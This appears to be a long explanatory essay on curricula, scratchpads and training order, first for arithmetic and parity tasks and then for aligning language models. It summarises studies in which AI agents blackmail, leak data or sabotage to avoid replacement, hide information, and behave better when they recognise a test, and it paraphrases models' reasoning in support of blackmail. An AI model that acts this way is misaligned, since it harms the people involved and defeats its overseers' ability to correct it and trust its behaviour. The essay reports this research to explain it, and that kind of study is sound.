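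Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, mixed a small share of these sparse inputs into random ones. Standard training drew from the whole mixture throughout, while the curriculum started with the sparse inputs and then moved to the whole mixture. They proved that if the sparse share is small enough, a two-layer network with the curriculum can learn the parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to *d*, the number of positions. Without the curriculum, no fully connected network of similar size can learn it in fewer than about *d*² steps. The proof assumes some noise in the updates and, for the curriculum, that the layers are trained one at a time.

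The proof concerns speed, but the experiments also show that the curriculum can change which solution a network learns. Abbe and colleagues trained networks on a fixed set of examples until the networks fitted them. At some set sizes, only the networks trained with the curriculum were accurate on new inputs, although the others had fitted the same examples. When sparse inputs were very rare, standard training needed a million examples, which is enough to learn this parity from random inputs alone.

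The curriculum did not always help. When half the inputs were sparse, it slowed training. When the target was the sum of two parities, it mostly helped with the parity that depended on fewer positions, and for one of these sums it made hardly any difference.

### Models that train on their own answers

In the parity experiments, the researchers had the right answers to all the examples. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, supplied right answers only for the easy problems and had the model label the harder ones itself. For addition with the digits reversed, the procedure was:

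1. Train a small transformer on 2 million sums of up to 16 digits, with correct answers.
2. Have the model answer 50,000 sums that are one digit longer.
3. If the task needs it, filter out answers that are probably wrong.
4. Add the remaining answers to the training data and train again, drawing half of the examples from the newest batch.
5. Return to step 2 with sums that are another digit longer.

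The model had no positional encodings and no special format apart from the reversed digits. The same loop worked on several other tasks:

| Task | Largest problems with correct answers supplied | Filter | Largest problems solved reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | None | 100 digits |
| Copying a string | 10 digits | None | Over 120 digits |
| Addition, normal order | 10 digits | Length | 70 digits |
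| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | Length and voting | 9 by 9 digits |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 steps | Voting | 30 steps |

By the end, the model has trained on sums almost as long as the ones in the test, so these results are not quite length generalization in the earlier sense. Still, the model's rule seems to have become more general. After more rounds, it could handle lengths further beyond the longest it had trained on, so Lee and colleagues could add several lengths at once. With a faster schedule, they reached 10-by-10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41, although they used test scores to decide which sizes to add.

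Both filters work without the correct answers. Models tend to drop digits or skip steps on problems that are too long for them, so the length filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. For voting on multiplication, the researchers trained five models from different random starting weights and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On 5-by-6-digit problems, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right.

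Without a filter, errors can compound. Wrong answers enter the training data, so the next model does slightly worse on the next length and produces more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. If each round kept 98% of the accuracy of the one before, accuracy would fall to 36% after 50 rounds. Without filtering, accuracy on addition in the normal order collapsed after a few rounds, and accuracy on 6-by-6-digit multiplication was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

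They also added wrong answers on purpose. The model tolerated a limited number of errors before it failed, and the limit was higher at round 20 than at round 5. Missing digits and off-by-one digits, which resembled the model's own mistakes, did more damage than random numbers. Further training did not correct old mistakes. On sums the model had once labelled wrongly, its accuracy fell over later rounds as it memorized the wrong labels.

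### Forgetting between stages

The loop keeps all the earlier data in the mix, but the curriculum in an October 2026 study did not. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained networks with about 10 million weights, not counting those for the vocabulary, to do arithmetic with written steps. The four training stages covered addition and subtraction, the multiplication table, longer multiplication, and long division. The later stages also included some addition and subtraction.

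After 30,000 steps, the main network correctly answered 86.7% of 300 problems that involved dividing by a single digit. Training then reached the end of the data file and restarted from the first stage, which contained no division. By step 50,000, the network got none of the 300 problems right, while its accuracy on addition had risen from 93% to 99%. A second network with a different design fell from 84.3% to 1.7% on division. The main network could still add after the division stage, probably because it had kept practising addition. Kasliwal recommends mixing every earlier skill into all later training, but did not test this.

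It is unclear how much the stages helped, because the successful runs also used a better way of writing out long division, one digit at a time. With an earlier curriculum and the older written steps, the same kind of network scored only 4% on division. Kasliwal did not try the new steps without the stages, and ran each configuration only once.

### Documents before demonstrations

The best-studied way to order training for values is to train the model first on documents that explain the principles and then on examples of the behaviour.

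Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, put the documents in a new stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They start from a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. A language model writes varied texts about the spec, including internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies (The Decoder, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*). The model in training learns to predict these texts, as in pretraining, and then trains on chats in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes. This is a form of synthetic document training, training on model-written texts that resemble pretraining data and describe intended values or behaviour.

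Li and colleagues showed the effect with a deliberately trivial example. The fine-tuning data were chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or because they favour American things. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

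The copies then also differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The affordability copy's answers favoured cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion, while the other copy's answers were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed their values less strongly, so the chats helped too, even though they fitted both values equally well. The documents also have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value. According to The Decoder, mentioning both in the training data without connecting them was not enough.

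The more practical test used a version of the agentic misalignment evaluation in which a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced. It can leak company data or put an employee in danger to prevent this. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning chat had one question and one answer, with no tools or emails. For comparison, the researchers trained other models without the documents, fine-tuning them on chats that included written reasoning about the spec, a method based on deliberative alignment.

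| Training | Harmful behaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful behaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. Together they greatly changed how agents behave, even though the fine-tuning chats contained no agents' actions. However, the documents did discuss self-preservation, the motive that the evaluation tests. The result therefore shows generalization from explanations and chats to actions, but it does not show generalization to an unrelated kind of misconduct.

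The documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed around 40 times fewer examples to reach about the same rate of harmful behaviour. Qwen3-32B needed around 60 times fewer if the examples had no written reasoning and around 10 times fewer if they did.

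The advantage could disappear with enough data. Fine-tuning with written reasoning alone brought Qwen3-32B close to zero harmful behaviour, so the documents had no room to improve its result on this test. Li and colleagues say that midtraining might add little when a developer uses a lot of computing power for later reasoning training, and that only harder tests could settle this.

### Constitution documents and stories

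Kutasov and colleagues did something similar with Claude's constitution. They also tried turning each document into a chat, in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. The models recalled the constitution better after training on the documents than after training on the chats. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is because models learn most facts from documents in pretraining. A chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts about itself might instead teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

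They added fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with the constitution. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail or similar temptations. The stories included the character's thinking as well as its actions, such as how it sets boundaries and stays calm under criticism. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other harmful behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

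This fits their earlier suggestion that a model falls back on pretraining when its alignment training gives too little guidance. Science fiction contains many AIs that turn on their makers, and the new stories change what the model has to fall back on. But the researchers don't know which part of the stories matters. The emphasis on good mental health may be important, or any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have the same effect.

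To test whether the improvement would last, they prepared four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku. One trained only on general chats and tasks. The other three trained first on the constitution documents, and then each on a different dataset: the same general data, good examples of harmless behaviour, or answers about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and their behaviour continued to improve. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Rewarding the model for finishing a task by any means would be a harder test.

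A model might also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues compared many experimental models trained on different sets of documents and then on a small amount of general chat data. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also answered open-ended questions more in line with it and blackmailed less. The researchers conclude that the models had partly internalized the content.

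That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence is a correlation across models, and larger document sets could improve recall and behaviour separately. In one of their own results, reinforcement learning improved the models' factual recall but not the values shown in their open-ended answers.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Other researchers have found weaker or shorter-lived effects. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment with three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose to behave well, the second on documents about AIs that choose to behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

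On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. On more realistic chats, the two copies with documents mostly scored about the same, whether the AIs in the documents had behaved well or badly. All three copies scored about equally on average across the tests of agents, though a blackmail test was an exception, where the documents about good behaviour helped. The documents described choices in invented scenarios instead of explaining a spec, and no examples of good behaviour followed them, so OpenAI did not test the combination that worked for Li and colleagues.

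Even harmless training can undo the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (*Alignment midtraining for animals*, 2026) found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. De la Fuente and Conmy (*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, 2026) continued training two of the Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had released, using general questions and the original Qwen3-32B's answers. At the worst point, the model that had received only fine-tuning lost 88% of its improvement on the agentic dilemmas, while the model that had trained on the documents before fine-tuning lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large.

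De la Fuente and Conmy also found some direct evidence about the order of training. Fine-tuning on chats written by Claude had made Qwen3-32B worse at difficult science questions. Mixing general examples answered by Qwen itself into the fine-tuning from the start restored most of this ability and kept the good behaviour. When they added them only afterwards, the science scores recovered but the good behaviour wore off. A value can therefore fade when training moves on to something else, much as Kasliwal's networks forgot division.

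### Settling an ambiguity

Teaching principles through documents before training on behaviour serves a different purpose from starting a curriculum with easy examples. With parity, a large enough set of examples completely determines the answer, and the sparse inputs help training find it. The cheese chats fit two values equally well regardless of their number or order, and the documents add information that the chats lack.

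Their role is closer to that of a prior, meaning what a learner already expects before it sees the evidence. In probability theory, evidence changes the odds between two explanations like this:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each example,

where the likelihood ratio says how much more probable the example is under one explanation than under the other. An ambiguous example has a ratio of 1, so a million of them leave the odds where the documents put them. Suppose instead that one value makes an example 95% likely and the other makes it 5% likely, which is a ratio of 19. Three such examples are enough to overturn prior odds of a thousand to one, because 19³ is 6,859.

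Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that gives fair precedence among qualified crews or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

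Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time. These 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished the motives, so it makes sense that they had more effect than thousands of ambiguous ones. This is still a serious weakness for developers, since real training data contain mistakes and some rewards favour the wrong behaviour.

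In ordinary chats, the charter copies with and without the conflicting examples knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often, although one of them now mostly ignored it when assigning crews. So a model's good answers about its constitution are weak evidence that it will follow it in practice, however closely answers and behaviour correlate among Anthropic's models.

Training on the documents also helped less with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 53% of the time with training on the documents and 19% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anybody applying them. In a separate experiment with an invented version of Python, models became less likely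 to follow the undemonstrated rules as fine-tuning went on.

Replacing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. With ambiguous examples, another model that had trained on the charter documents led by 34 points in following the charter after fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often discussed the charter, and sometimes quoted it, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they acknowledge that leading developers may have better methods. But their results fit those of Li and colleagues, whose documents worked best when the later examples were consistent with them.

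Most of these experiments compare models trained with and without the documents, so they don't show whether the documents have to come first. A researcher could test that by training three copies of a model: one on the documents before the fine-tuning examples, one on the documents after the examples, and one on both mixed together.

### Going from easy to hard with values

A closer counterpart to the arithmetic curricula would train a single value on easy cases and then on harder ones. For honesty, the model might first practise admitting small mistakes that nobody minds, then giving users unwelcome news, and finally reporting that it has failed at a long task.

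The parity experiments suggest a problem with this order. Sparse inputs were easy because each one showed clearly which positions mattered. Low-stakes cases of honesty are easy in a less useful way, because the honest answer usually also pleases the user. A model that started with thousands of them could learn to please people instead of being honest, and the harder cases would then have to undo this. It might be better to start with short cases that isolate what matters. For example, the same false sentence could appear in a novel and in an engineer's report to a client, so that the main difference is whether it deceives anyone.

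The self-improvement loop would be even riskier. Lee and colleagues could define a slightly harder problem as one with another digit, but they point out that nobody has a precise measure of difficulty for most real tasks. Moral situations have no obvious equivalent of adding a digit. If a developer chose new cases that were too hard, the model would label many of them wrongly and then train on those labels.

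The filters would also be much weaker. A dishonest answer need not be shorter than an honest one, so the length filter would be useless. Voting works when different models make different mistakes. Suppose five models each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and we keep an answer only when at least four agree. If their mistakes are independent, we keep a right answer in 73.7% of cases and a wrong one in 0.7%, so about 99% of the answers we keep are right. If all five have learned to flatter the user and make the same mistakes, every answer passes the vote and only 80% are right.

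The models are likely to make the same mistakes about values, because they would have the same pretraining and the same fine-tuning examples. In Africa and Mani's experiments with consistency training, sycophancy got worse more often than it got better.

An error avalanche in arithmetic is easy to notice, since a researcher can generate sums of any length and check the answers with a calculator. But a model whose values were drifting could become more consistent and more confident with each round, and its own judgements would not reveal the drift. To detect it, people would have to label new cases in every round, and they disagree most on the hardest cases.

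A program can check some parts of honesty, such as whether an agent's report of its test results matches the log. A developer could make the tasks longer, give the agent more reason to hide its failures, and keep only the reports that match. The loop would then have a reliable filter at every level of difficulty, but only for statements that a program can verify. It would not catch answers that are literally true but misleading.

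## Scratchpads, and teaching a model the reasons for its behaviour

A training example for addition can include the working as well as the answer. Similarly, an example of an assistant turning down a chance to cheat can include the assistant's reasons. Written working helps transformers a great deal with arithmetic, although the steps they learn can still fail on longer problems. Anthropic has found that adding reasons to examples of good behaviour can also make a large difference. It is less clear how much the reasons a model later writes affect what it does.

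### Turning one hard computation into many easy ones

If a transformer has to answer immediately, the whole computation must fit within its fixed number of layers. With a scratchpad, the model writes an intermediate result, runs again with that result as part of its input, and continues for as many steps as the problem needs.

For parity, the intermediate result can be a single bit that records whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the string 11011011, the model writes this tally:

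| Input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last entry is 0, so the number of 1s is even. To write each entry, the model needs only the previous entry and the next input bit. It repeats the previous entry if the bit is 0 and switches it if the bit is 1. The model therefore has only four cases to learn, whereas there are more than a million strings of 20 bits.

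In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced scratchpads for transformers. In their training example for 29 + 57, the scratchpad contained the steps of the schoolbook method: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and carries 0. They fine-tuned models of up to a billion weights on sums of at most eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with a scratchpad did better than smaller ones.

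Writing a result down also stops small errors from building up. Wen and colleagues suggested that a little noise can push a carry over a boundary while the model is only tracking it internally. Once the model has written the carry down as "1", the next step starts from exactly 1.

Nye and colleagues also trained models to predict a computer program's output by writing out each line as it ran, along with the value of every variable. This raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5% on simple artificial programs, but lowered it from 10% to 5% on programs written by people. The model has to learn how to write out the steps, and the 374 training tasks for the human-written programs were not enough.

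### Written steps that fail on longer inputs

Scratchpads do not guarantee length generalization. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned pretrained models on parity without a scratchpad. Models with 244 million and 64 billion weights failed on longer strings in much the same way. To see what a model had learned, the researchers fixed the length at 30 bits and trained only on strings with 10 to 20 1s. The model was perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it. They concluded that it was counting all the 1s at once and had learned the answer for each total separately.

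They then fine-tuned models to write the running tally, but accuracy still fell on strings longer than those in training. The models made mistakes on these strings even in the first few entries, where the tally was no longer than usual. The models were failing to attend to the right bit of the input. The four-case rule can't have been the main problem, since it is the same for every entry. Padding the strings so that the right bit was always the same distance away helped but did not solve the problem.

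Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on the longest problems. Anil and colleagues described parity as a series of coin flips and showed a large pretrained model a few short worked examples, without changing its weights. The model could then often follow the same pattern for as many as 20 flips. Ordinary fine-tuning on the written steps made it better at short problems but worse at the longest ones. So the pretrained model already had a fairly general way of following written steps, and fine-tuning replaced it with a narrower one. The advantage of prompting depended on this ability, though. On a second task, tracking variables through a short program, the pretrained model was weak to begin with, and putting worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning made little difference.

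Zhou and colleagues later got models to generalize on parity by using a running tally in a different format. So whether a scratchpad produces a general algorithm depends on how easily the model can find the information it needs for the next step.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a measure of which tasks need written steps in the first place. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that a model has to consider together to do noticeably better than guessing. More exactly, it is the smallest *k* for which some set *S* of *k* positions satisfies

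*I*(*X*[*S*], *P̂*; *Y*) ≥ 1/*n*ᶜ for some constant *c*.

Here *n* is the length of the input, *X*[*S*] is the tokens at those positions, *P̂* is the frequency of each token in the whole input, and *Y* is the answer. The mutual information *I* measures how much *X*[*S*] and *P̂* together reduce uncertainty about *Y*.

Take the version of parity in which the answer is the product of five particular numbers out of a hundred, each 1 or −1. Any four of the five leave the answer a coin flip, so the globality degree is 5. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer starting from random weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs get longer. If the answer depended on half of the numbers, however many there were, training would have nothing to build on. (The parity of a whole string is different, because the count of 1s already determines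 the answer.)

A scratchpad can lower the globality degree. If the model writes the running products *y*₁ = *x*₁, *y*₂ = *y*₁*x*₂, *y*₃ = *y*₂*x*₃ and so on, each product depends on only two earlier tokens, and transformers learn the task easily.

The researchers' main example was a puzzle whose input lists arrows joining 2*n* points into either one large ring or two rings of equal size. The model has to decide whether a path connects two given points. Any *n* − 1 arrows look the same in both cases, so the model must combine at least *n* of them. A transformer with 10 million weights could not learn the puzzle for *n* = 7 within 100,000 training steps. For a variant with three rings, Abbe and colleagues proved under some technical assumptions that training can't produce a model that does even slightly better than guessing as the rings grow.

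They also proved that giving the model room to write doesn't help with this variant if the training data contain no steps to imitate, so someone has to supply useful ones. The proof applies to networks trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model has already seen a great deal of written reasoning.

For the rings, the useful steps are to start at one point and write down each point the arrows lead to. With these steps in the training data, a transformer learned the puzzle easily. But Abbe and colleagues also trained it on paths of 6 steps and tested it on paths of 12, keeping the number of points and arrows at 24. It was perfect on the training lengths and failed on the longer paths. The full list of steps let the model learn something about how long a path usually is, although it only needed to follow the next arrow.

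### Hiding the earlier steps

They fixed this with an inductive scratchpad, in which the model computes each new state from the question and the previous state alone:

*s*ᵢ = *g*(*Q*, *s*ᵢ₋₁),

where *Q* is the question and *g* is the rule for a single step. The researchers blocked attention to all the older states and renumbered the positions, so that every step looked to the model like the first one. It could no longer tell how far along it was, so it couldn't learn a rule that depended on that.

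With this change, the model followed paths longer than those in its training data. Models trained on parity up to 30 bits worked up to 50 or 55, depending on the random seed. On addition problems, models trained on up to 10 digits worked up to 18 with one format, and models trained on up to 4 digits worked up to 26 with another, less natural format. Both formats needed extra characters in the input to help the model keep its place.

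Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, kept the model's place in another way. They based their scratchpad on the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a tape. In a Turing Program, each written step copies the previous one with a few small edits. The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column that the model is adding. The brackets hold the carry and the result so far. For 4324 + 139, the model writes:

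| Written step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 432e + 13j (1, 3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| 43c + 1d (0, 63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d + b (0, 463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e + ∧ (0, 4463) | 4, with nothing left in the second number |

The model drops each pair of digits after adding them, so the next digits to add are always at the end of the two numbers. It needs to copy reliably and make a small change, but it never has to locate a particular column, such as the 17th. Hou and colleagues combined this method with a positional encoding that suits copying, in which some attention heads attend only to the nearest few tokens and the others attend to all tokens without position information. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model was 98% accurate on 100-digit addition and about 97% accurate on multiplication by one- or three-digit numbers.

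Any algorithm can in principle be written as a Turing Program, but the working is long. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes roughly 15,000 digits. Hou and colleagues describe their training data as cumbersome, and results on the longest sums still varied with the random seed. They also trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines, and the models worked on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. But in that experiment the models predicted only one step at a time, so errors could not accumulate.

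### Executing whole programs

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since taken the same approach much further. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, they trained a transformer with about 60 million weights to run programs in MicroPy, a small programming language in which any computation can be written. The model receives a program and performs one tiny operation at a time, such as looking up a variable's value or choosing a branch of an "if". The language has only a small, fixed set of these operations.

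A scratchpad for a long program would soon grow longer than any the model had seen in training. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues used a method called PENCIL, which deletes the working for each part of the computation once that part is finished and keeps only the result.

The model was trained on randomly generated programs that took at most 128 lines to execute. It was then tested on programs people had written for copying bits, binary addition, multiplication and solving small logic problems. Some took as many as 7,552 lines, about 60 times the limit in training, and the model predicted every token correctly. The result comes from one training run, and the model can't handle a program whose current state exceeds 4,096 tokens.

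The 60-fold figure is impressive, though the method generalizes to long computations by giving the model only steps that are no longer than those in training. This solution is legitimate, but it only works if the task breaks down into a limited set of small operations and the model has practised all of them.

Some tasks don't break down so well. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to solve four puzzles one move at a time. In Block World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, and a move is legal if the block is on top of its stack. The best model solved 97% of new puzzles of the sizes in its training data and 81% of larger ones. In River Crossing, every move must leave everyone on both banks safe, so the model has to check the whole situation each time. No model solved any River Crossing puzzles,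 even at the sizes in its training data. River Crossing also has many more possible moves, so the need to check the whole situation may not be the only reason the models failed.

Small errors matter more when a solution is long. If a model makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step, its chance of completing *L* steps without a mistake is (1 − *ε*)ᴸ. With *ε* = 0.001, it completes a 10-move solution 99% of the time. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, which the same model would complete only 36% of the time.

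### Repeating the layers instead of writing

A model can also take more steps without writing any of them down. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the same small group of layers repeatedly, feeding its output back in along with the original input. The number of passes grew with the length of the problem.

The model was trained on the right answers and the number of passes, but no intermediate results. Its answer had to be correct after 10 passes for a 10-bit string and after 11 for an 11-bit string. This pushed the layers towards a step that works at any point in the process. A model trained on parity for strings of up to 20 bits was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits. During use, the model could decide when to stop by choosing the pass after which its confidence was highest.

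With looping, nobody has to write out training steps by hand, though someone still has to know how many passes each problem takes. But a person can no longer read the working, because the intermediate results exist only as lists of numbers inside the network. That doesn't matter much for parity, but it would matter for a model deciding whether to report its failed tests.

### Adding reasons to examples of good behaviour

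Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* contains the clearest evidence that teaching a model reasons helps it learn values. Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misbehaviour on the agentic misalignment evaluation by training on similar situations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing on the evaluation fell only from 22% to 15%.

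The researchers then had Claude write the responses with an extra instruction in its system prompt, which they deleted before training. The most effective version told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly, follow established rules even when it disagreed with them, and leave final decisions to people. The assistant still declined the opportunity to misbehave in every example, but it now more often discussed its ethical reasons instead of ignoring the opportunity. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset and found a similar pattern, so differences in dataset size don't explain it.

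A second kind of data worked with far fewer examples. In these chats, the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight. The assistant, which has no tools and nothing to gain, gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
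| No additional training | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant declines (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant declines and gives ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| The same with more data (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

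Training on three million tokens of advice thus worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall misbehaviour score in a broader automated audit. This is better evidence of a general value than its low score on the dilemmas, because the audit covers many other problems and the advice chats didn't closely resemble either test.

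To produce the advice, Claude wrote a dilemma based on a section of the constitution, improved the dilemma, and drafted an answer. It then reread the whole conversation alongside that section and rewrote the answer to fit the section better. Skipping the improvement to the dilemma made little difference, but skipping the final rewrite raised the rate of harmful behaviour to 19%, which removed most of the benefit.

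Reasons may help because behaviour alone underspecifies what caused it. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone may have judged it wrong, thought the threat would fail, or not noticed the compromising email. All three fit the example, but they lead to different behaviour when a threat would work. If the assistant also explains why it would be wrong to use someone's private life as leverage, that rules out more of the alternatives. The running tally does something similar for parity, since few of the many methods that give the answer "even" would also produce the whole tally.

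But these comparisons changed more than the reasons. The extra instruction asked for openness and deference to people, so it may have improved the assistant's judgement as well as its explanations. The rewriting step could also change the advice. The jump to 19% therefore shows that the quality of the answers matters a lot, but not how much of that quality comes from the reasons. A stricter test would keep each decision the same and delete only the explanation.

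*ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind on harmful requests. The researchers removed the written reasoning from refusals in the training data and kept it in ordinary answers. The effect differed between models. Removing the reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model slightly safer, lowering its average on safety tests from 29.6% to 27.0% (lower is safer). Reasons therefore don't automatically help, though refusing a harmful request is simpler than handling a dilemma, and a model with 600 million weights may have little use for moral arguments.

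Extended thinking, the separate reasoning that a Claude model can write before its answer, was off in all of Anthropic's datasets in this comparison. The ethical reasoning in these examples was part of the answer that the user sees. The experiments therefore show the effect of training a model to explain good behaviour to people, not of training how it thinks in private.

The advice training changed how the model reasoned about its own situation. Before the training, models that blackmailed Kyle often argued that the wipe would end their ability to serve American interests, and one described blackmail as an ethical grey area. In an excerpt from after the training, the model considers five options. It rejects blackmail, rejects telling the company's leadership about the affair because that would be using gossip as a weapon, and accepts the wipe as a legitimate decision. It had practised advising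 people and now applied the same standards to itself. However, the excerpt was selected, and it can't show that this reasoning caused the decision.

### Training a model to reason about a written policy

OpenAI trains the private reasoning directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that Guan and colleagues developed for its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer:

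1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show it requests together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and have it reason about the policy before answering.
3. Keep the good responses, delete the policy from the prompts, and fine-tune the model on what remains. The model now has to recall the policy by itself.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which another model that can read the policy scores the results.

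In earlier methods, developers used their rules to label or grade answers, and the model had to work out the rules from the examples. Deliberative alignment trains the model to include the rules in its reasoning. In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple cipher, how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing and refuses.

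OpenAI found that its o1 model gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Consistency training on refusals had reduced harmful answers but made models refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI also reports that the method generalized well to unfamiliar safety situations. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides this training, so the comparison can't show how much the method contributed. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* provides more direct support. It found that models that learned to reason from written guidelines resisted unfamiliar attacks much better.

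When Li and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models with a version of this method, one improved far more than the other on the agentic dilemmas. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained this way back to the base model, meaning the model before safety training. This fits Anthropic's suggestion that models fall back on pretraining.

The most demanding test so far concerned deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a policy against scheming before acting. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which covers the same project, reports that o3's rate of covert actions across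 26 evaluations fell from 13.0% to 0.4%.

Apollo Research cautions that the training did not eliminate the behaviour and that the models became better at recognising the evaluations as tests. The Decoder reports that the researchers found that recognising a test caused models to scheme less. Some of the drop from 13.0% to 0.4% may therefore reflect better behaviour in tests rather than greater honesty in general. A model that has learned to think about a policy before acting may also think more about why someone has put it in such an odd situation.

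### Whether the written reasons produce the behaviour

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. For a long parity problem, the tally has to be at least partly faithful, because the model can't generally work out the answer without it. But a model may not need to write anything to decide whether to refuse a request.

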